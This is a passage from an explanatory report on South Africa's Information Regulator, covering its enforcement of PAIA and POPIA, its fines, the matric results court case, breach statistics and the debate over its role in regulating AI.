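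The Regulator had laid a similar complaint against the information officer of the Road Traffic Management Corporation, which had ignored an order to disclose how it set its fees. Police officers may not know that ignoring a PAIA notice is an offence, which makes such complaints harder to pursue.

Other bodies have responded to orders by going to court. A complainant asked the mining company Sibanye-Stillwater for its annual reports on community projects that it had promised as a condition of its mining licences. Tlakula listed it as a new case in March 2024, and the Regulator ordered disclosure on 2 June 2026. By the end of August, the Regulator had named Sibanye-Stillwater and the JSE among the bodies that had challenged its decisions. Many requesters complain to the Regulator to avoid the cost and delay of litigation, and these challenges reintroduce both. The bodies are still entitled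 to go to court, which may find some of the orders wrong.

The Regulator wants Parliament to let it fine bodies that ignore PAIA notices. It has also proposed that it be allowed to release records itself if an institution fails to do so within 180 days of an order. This would deal more directly with cases like Myburgh's than a fine, but only if the Regulator could obtain copies of the records.

### Has access to information come second?

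The Zuma tax case is the clearest evidence against the old fear that a joint regulator would favour secrecy. In 2019 the amaBhungane Centre for Investigative Journalism and the journalist Warren Thompson asked the South African Revenue Service (SARS) for former president Jacob Zuma's tax records. SARS refused, and the requesters went to the Constitutional Court, which ruled in May 2023 that the law had to allow disclosure of taxpayer information when the public interest required it. SARS refused a new request that December, and this time they complained to the Regulator. On 12 November 2025 it ordered SARS to disclose Zuma's returns, assessments and correspondence, although privacy would have given it an easy reason to refuse.

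The Regulator has also remained active in PAIA casework. In 2023/24 it received about three times as many complaints under POPIA (1,044) as under PAIA, but nine of the eleven Enforcement Committee matters described in its annual report concerned PAIA. It assessed 108 bodies under PAIA and only 13 under POPIA, though a POPIA assessment can involve a much deeper investigation.

Access to information comes second to privacy in public awareness and in enforcement powers. In the Regulator's national survey that year, 33% of people knew of their right to privacy and 19% of their right of access to information. Parliament created the difference in powers by letting the Regulator impose administrative fines under POPIA but not under PAIA. A separate PAIA commissioner with the same powers would have faced the same difficulty with the SSA. Amending PAIA would therefore do more for requesters than splitting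 the Regulator.

### A possible role in artificial intelligence

POPIA already applies to artificial intelligence (AI) systems that process personal information. The government and the Regulator's former members have been discussing who should supervise the rest of what these systems do.

Mzekandaba (2026) interviewed the Regulator's leaders in September 2026 for *InfoReg unpacks regulatory complexities posed by AI*. Tlakula complained that South Africa did not "even have a national AI policy, so it's a free for all". Boikanyo, the incoming chief executive, said that POPIA does not let organisations keep personal information for longer than its purpose requires, but that AI models often retain it and the Regulator does not know what then happens to it. Mukelani Dimba, the executive for education and communication, said developers tended to consult the Regulator only when they were ready to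 expand a system, when it was too late to build in privacy.

The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies published a draft AI policy for comment on 10 April 2026. It withdrew the draft on 26 April, after the news site News24 found that it cited journals that did not exist. At least 10% of the draft's academic references were fictitious, according to DLA Piper's *Withdrawal of South Africa draft AI policy* (2026). The minister, Solly Malatsi, said AI-generated citations were the most plausible explanation. He formally withdrew the draft in a gazette dated 12 June, as ITWeb reported.

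According to Webber Wentzel's *Draft national AI policy*, the draft would have made the Regulator responsible for data privacy in a system of shared oversight. The communications regulator, the Competition Commission and the financial regulators would have overseen their own fields, and a National AI Regulatory Forum would have co-ordinated them. The draft also proposed several new bodies, including an AI Regulatory Authority and an AI Ethics Board. The law firm Werksmans pointed out that it was unclear which of these bodies would lead on privacy. One of the new bodies might therefore have competed with the Regulator.

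Snail ka Mtuze, a former member of the Regulator, thinks it should not become the AI regulator. He proposes an independent AI institute that would work with the Regulator on data protection (Mzekandaba, 2026, *InfoReg must not be AI regulator, says ex-member*). He wants the President to create the institute by proclamation immediately, so that it is already in place when a policy and legislation follow.

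Baker McKenzie's *South African AI policy moves towards approval* (2026) reported in February that the government had chosen to rely on existing regulators rather than a single AI regulator. The case for this approach is that existing regulators already have legal powers and know their industries. It would also avoid another start-up as long as POPIA's, whose transition year ended more than seven and a half years after the President signed the Act. But critics cited in Michalsons' *South African AI policy guidance and overview* warn that dividing the work could fragment the rules and stretch the country's limited supply of AI specialists.

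Snail ka Mtuze has good reason to oppose a third mandate for an office that already struggles to enforce PAIA. His proposal for a quick start is less convincing, because the proclamations of 2014 and 2020 brought into force powers that Parliament had already granted, and there is no equivalent AI law. An institute that the President created now could do research and give advice, but it would probably need an Act of Parliament before it could issue binding orders.

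## Enforcing POPIA since July 2021

After the transition year, the Regulator could act against organisations that broke POPIA's conditions. By the end of August 2026 it had imposed six fines totalling R10.8 million and confirmed the payment of R200,000. Most of the difference between the two amounts comes from two R5 million fines on government departments, both of which went to court. Fines are rare because the Act makes them the last step in a long procedure, and in most cases the Regulator can fine an organisation only after it has ignored an order.

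### From complaint to fine

In chapters 10 and 11 of POPIA, the Parliament of South Africa gave the Regulator a choice at almost every step:

1. A case begins with a complaint, which anyone may submit, with an organisation's report of a security compromise, or with the Regulator's own decision to investigate or assess someone. The Regulator can drop a complaint that is trivial, too old or made in bad faith. It can also try to settle it or pass it to another regulator.
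2. The Regulator investigates. It can summon witnesses and, with a warrant, search premises. It can also send an information notice, which obliges an organisation to answer questions about its processing. ITWeb reported that it planned to send one to Standard Bank after a breach there.
3. The Regulator may refer the case to the Enforcement Committee, which makes a finding and recommends what to do.
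4. The members decide whether to issue an enforcement notice, what it should require and how long the remedy period should be. The responsible party has 30 days to appeal to the High Court, and an appeal suspends the notice. The remedy period cannot end before those 30 days do, except in urgent cases, when it can be as short as three days.
5. A responsible party that does not comply commits an offence. The Regulator can then issue an infringement notice with a fine of up to R10 million. A criminal court could instead impose a fine, up to ten years in prison, or both.
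6. The offender has 30 days to pay, arrange instalments or choose a criminal trial. If it does none of these, the Regulator can file a certified statement of the debt with a court, and the statement has the effect of a civil judgment.

The Regulator's members do not have to agree with the Enforcement Committee. In May 2026 the Information Regulator (2026) issued an enforcement notice to Central Johannesburg TVET College, a vocational college, in a case about an e-mail. The committee had found that the college did not break the rule on using personal information for a new purpose. The members decided that it did, because the complainants had not consented and no other legal ground applied. According to Dullabh (2026), in *Information Regulator's first enforcement notice for 2026*, the college had 90 days to take some steps and 120 days to take others.

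### First National Bank

The case of First National Bank (FNB), one of the country's four biggest banks, shows how the Regulator can fine an organisation before it has ignored a notice. In February 2023 a customer applying for a home loan on FNB's mobile app found other applicants' details and told the Regulator. News24 (2024) reported that a glitch had given some customers access to functions meant for bank staff. According to Techpoint Africa's *First National Bank glitch exposed 88 customers, South African regulator reveals*, 3,173 customers had this access and 696 of them discovered it.

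The Regulator said in April 2024 that its assessment was almost finished, but it announced the result only on 26 October 2026. Mzekandaba (2026), in *FNB issued with R1m fine for POPIA violation*, quotes its findings. The glitch had exposed the personal information of 88 people, including nine account numbers, to 696 unauthorised people. The Regulator found that FNB's safeguards fell short of section 19's security requirements. It also criticised how the bank classified and responded to repeated incidents, and its rules on keeping personal information.

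On their own, these failings would have led only to an enforcement notice. The nine account numbers made an immediate fine possible, because section 105 makes some failures to protect account numbers offences in themselves. Such a failure is an offence only if it is serious or persistent and likely to cause substantial damage or distress, and if the organisation knew, or should have known, of the risk and failed to take reasonable steps.

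The Regulator concluded that FNB should have known and had not taken such steps. On the likely damage, it argued that someone could combine the exposed details with information from unrelated breaches to build complete profiles of the nine customers. This is plausible, but it makes the seriousness of FNB's failure depend partly on other organisations' failures. FNB could contest the point if it chose a trial, where proving that it had taken all reasonable steps would be a defence.

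The fine was R1 million, a tenth of the maximum and about R11,400 for each person exposed. Section 109 lists eight factors for setting a fine, including the kind of information, the number of people affected and whether the offender could have prevented the breach, but gives no scale of amounts. The repeated incidents favoured a higher fine and the small number of people affected a lower one.

### What became of the fines

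| Body | Fine | Reason | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | R5 million, July 2023 | Did not comply with a notice that followed a security compromise in 2021 | Still in court in August 2026 |
| Electoral Commission | R100,000, November 2024 | Did not show in time that it had complied with a notice about leaked candidate lists | Paid |
| Department of Basic Education | R5 million, December 2024 | Gave no undertaking to stop publishing exam results in newspapers | High Court set it aside; Regulator seeking leave to appeal |
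| Lancet Laboratories | R100,000 | Did not comply with a notice about unreported security compromises | Paid |
| Blouberg Local Municipality | R500,000 | Did not comply in time with a notice about an employee's details on its website | Court cut it to R250,000; recovery under way |
| FT Rams Consulting | R100,000 | Direct marketing | Regulator still processing it in September 2026 |
| First National Bank | R1 million, October 2026 | Failed to protect account numbers | 30 days to pay, arrange instalments or choose a trial |

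Press lists of fines are often longer than this because they include enforcement notices. Mzekandaba's article on FNB, for example, lists the credit bureau TransUnion, the pharmacy chain Dis-Chem and the police among the bodies fined. Ndlovu (2024), in *Info Regulator slaps TransUnion with enforcement notice*, reported only an order to TransUnion, after a large breach in 2022. The Information Regulator lists enforcement notices, not fines, for Dis-Chem and the police, and another for WhatsApp in April 2025. Its list omits the notices to TransUnion and the Electoral Commission.

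The Justice Department's case was the first to end in a fine. It began with a security compromise in September 2021 that locked employees out of the department's systems, according to the Information Regulator's *Enforcement notice issued to the Department of Justice and Constitutional Development* (2023). The Regulator issued the notice in May 2023 and the fine two months later. The Electoral Commission's case moved much faster. The Information Regulator (2024) ordered the commission in September 2024 to improve its safeguards, after candidate lists for that year's elections leaked, and had announced a fine by mid-November.

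The municipality of Blouberg, in Limpopo province, was the first test of what happens when an offender does not pay a fine. Moonstone reported that the municipality challenged the fine, but according to the Information Regulator (2026), the Regulator itself went to court, under section 109(5). In April 2026, a judge in Polokwane found the R500,000 fine excessive and halved it to R250,000 because the breach affected one person, the municipality had removed the information and this was its first violation.

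Section 109(5) does not mention a judge revising the amount. If other courts follow the Polokwane example, the Regulator will have to defend the size of any fine it tries to collect. Courts could also reduce many other fines for the third reason, because most offenders in the early years of a law are first offenders.

Another limitation of fining a government department is that the money returns to the government that funds it, because under section 109(9) all fines go into the National Revenue Fund, the government's main account. Mzekandaba reported that Snail ka Mtuze told a conference in November 2026 that fining a department may not achieve much for the public, although it had made clear that the state also has to comply.

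### The remedy period

Tlakula explains the poor results differently. "The weakness in POPIA is the grace period," she said at a briefing on 31 August 2026, meaning the remedy period. She said that public bodies tend to comply within that period, and the Regulator then cannot proceed with a fine. Mzekandaba (2026), in *POPIA grace period limits regulator's fines*, presents this as a concession to public bodies.

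The Regulator can fine only for an alleged offence, and an organisation that obeys the Regulator's notice, even on the last day, has usually committed none. This also applies to companies, since the relevant sections cover every responsible party.

A shorter remedy period would not solve the problem, because an offender could still avoid the fine by complying before the deadline. The Regulator often allows more time than it has to. In August 2026 it gave the South African Bureau of Standards 90 days to correct failings that the Regulator had found after a ransomware attack in 2024. According to Moonstone, these included known but unfixed vulnerabilities and the lack of an incident response plan.

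The argument for seeking compliance rather than a fine works well for faults that an organisation can still correct. If the bureau repairs its systems, the people whose information it holds will be safer, and a fine would take money from the body that has to pay for the repairs. The argument is weaker for a leak, because repairs can't undo the disclosure to people who have already seen the information.

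The rule also gives organisations little reason to spend money on security before the Regulator contacts them. If an organisation breaks the conditions and then obeys the notice, the breach does not count against it when a later fine is set, because the Act refers to previous offences, not previous breaches. Victims can claim damages under section 99 without proving intent or negligence, but only through the courts.

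The remedy period does not explain why the two largest fines remain unpaid, because neither department avoided its fine by complying. It does prevent the Regulator from imposing some fines in the first place, and these are much harder to count. Parliament could address this by extending section 105's approach to other serious or persistent breaches, while still letting organisations correct lesser faults without a fine.

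### The dispute over matric results

South African newspapers publish the results of the matric exams, which pupils write at the end of secondary school. The newspapers used to print names, but now they print only exam numbers and results. In January 2022 the lobby group AfriForum, the news site Maroela Media and a pupil obtained a court order, by agreement, for the 2021 results to be published in this form. The Regulator was a party to the case.

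Two years later the Regulator assessed the practice on its own initiative and decided that it was unlawful without the consent of the pupils or their guardians. The court dates the resulting enforcement notice to 6 November 2024, although the Regulator's statements give 4 and 18 November. The notice barred the Department of Basic Education from publishing the 2024 results in newspapers and required it to use schools or its secure SMS service instead. The department also had to change its numbering system and, from 2025, obtain consent.

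The department announced that it would publish anyway. On 23 December the Regulator fined it R5 million for not promising to stop within 31 days, according to the Information Regulator's *Infringement notice with R5 million administrative fine* (2024). The Regulator also asked the High Court for an urgent order against publication. The department pointed out that the Regulator's assessment had taken more than ten months, according to Judge Ronel Tolmay in *The Information Regulator and Minister of Basic Education*. Tolmay found the matter was not urgent, and the results appeared on 14 January 2025.

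The department's appeal depended on whether an exam number identifies anyone. The Regulator argued that schools receive the numbers in sequence and that pupils sit in the same order, so classmates could work out one another's results. The department replied that this was far-fetched and that it had never received a complaint of harm.

On 12 December 2025 a full bench of the High Court in Pretoria agreed with the department and set aside both the enforcement notice and the fine. Moonstone's *Matric results* (2025) reports that Judge Omphemetse Mooki held that information identifies a person only if a reader can make the connection "without any particular diligence". Here a pupil would have to remember the seating weeks later, understand the numbering and match the numbers to classmates. Mooki called the theory "fanciful" and "akin to a poorly constructed thought experiment". The Regulator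 had no empirical evidence that anyone did this, and its assessment report had not explained how pupils would do it.

The Regulator's biggest mistake was failing to gather evidence. It could have asked pupils at a few schools to find their classmates' results in a newspaper.

Its legal argument is stronger. Section 1 of POPIA lists "any identifying number" only as an example of information about an identifiable person, so Snail ka Mtuze goes too far in saying that it plainly makes an exam number personal information. But the section also treats information as identifying if someone can link it to a person by "a reasonably foreseeable method". An ITWeb commentary applies much the same test to exam numbers. Mooki's test is narrower, and Michalsons reads it as excluding information that needs extra steps or insider knowledge to trace. Companies could use it to argue that customer numbers without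 names fall outside POPIA.

The court also left open whether the Regulator had been entitled to issue the notice without going to the Enforcement Committee, because it had already found that the exam numbers were not personal information. The Regulator argued that it did not need to go to the committee. Section 91 gives this argument some support, since it treats an assessment report as equivalent to an enforcement notice, but under section 95 the Regulator issues a notice after considering the committee's recommendation.

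The Regulator applied for leave to appeal on 31 December 2025. One of its arguments was that the court had no power to accept the department's appeal, which was six days late. The High Court refused leave on 3 June 2026 and ordered the Regulator to pay costs (Moyo, 2026, *Information Regulator flunks matric results appeal*). The court held that courts have an implied power to excuse lateness, and that another court was unlikely to reach a different result. The law firm Werksmans called the refusal unfortunate because the legal questions were important. The Regulator then asked the Supreme Court of Appeal for leave, which AfriForum said it would oppose. In mid-November 2026 the Regulator was still waiting for an answer, and the department remained free to publish.

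### Breach reports and complaints

By the end of August 2026 the Regulator had received more than 8,000 reports of security compromises, 1,220 of them since 1 April. That is at least 244 a month, compared with 198 a month in 2024/25 according to *InfoReg strengthens cyber defences as breaches mount* (Malinga, 2026). Tlakula expected more than 3,000 reports for the full financial year and called the situation "very alarming".

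The Regulator has more reports to deal with, but the increase does not necessarily mean that organisations protect information less well than before. Attacks may have become more common, or organisations may be more willing to report them. Reporting has also become easier because the Regulator now accepts reports online. The Regulator also asks organisations to report as soon as they are reasonably sure of a compromise, without waiting for confirmation.

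More reports could be a sign of better compliance, because POPIA requires organisations to report breaches. Breaches that organisations illegally hide do not appear in the figures. According to ITWeb, Lancet Laboratories did not report its breaches to the Regulator or to the people affected. Tshepo Boikanyo, the Regulator's executive for POPIA, says that other organisations also fail to report breaches.

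The totals also count a leak affecting 88 people the same as one affecting millions. Compliance would be easier to judge from figures on how many people each breach affected, how long organisations took to report it and how often the Regulator first heard of it from someone else. Tlakula said she thought South Africa was among the world's worst countries for cyber security. However, the security company Surfshark ranked it 42nd for breaches in the first quarter of 2026, according to *InfoReg concerned by 'alarming' rate of data breaches* (Mzekandaba, 2026).

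Complaints have risen too, from 1,384 under both laws in 2023/24 to more than 3,800 in the year before the August briefing. The Regulator began accepting POPIA complaints online in October 2025, which may explain part of the increase.

About a tenth of the 3,800 complaints concerned direct marketing. Section 69 generally bans direct marketing by "electronic communication" unless the recipient has consented or is already a customer. The Regulator says this covers telephone calls, and the marketing industry disagrees. The industry has a reasonable argument, because the Act defines an electronic communication as a message that the network or the recipient's device stores until the recipient collects it, which describes a voicemail much better than a live call.

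The Regulator has referred two cases about marketing calls, involving the insurer OUTsurance and the mobile network MTN, to the Enforcement Committee. The committee can make recommendations, but the Regulator cannot decide on them until the President appoints enough members for a quorum.
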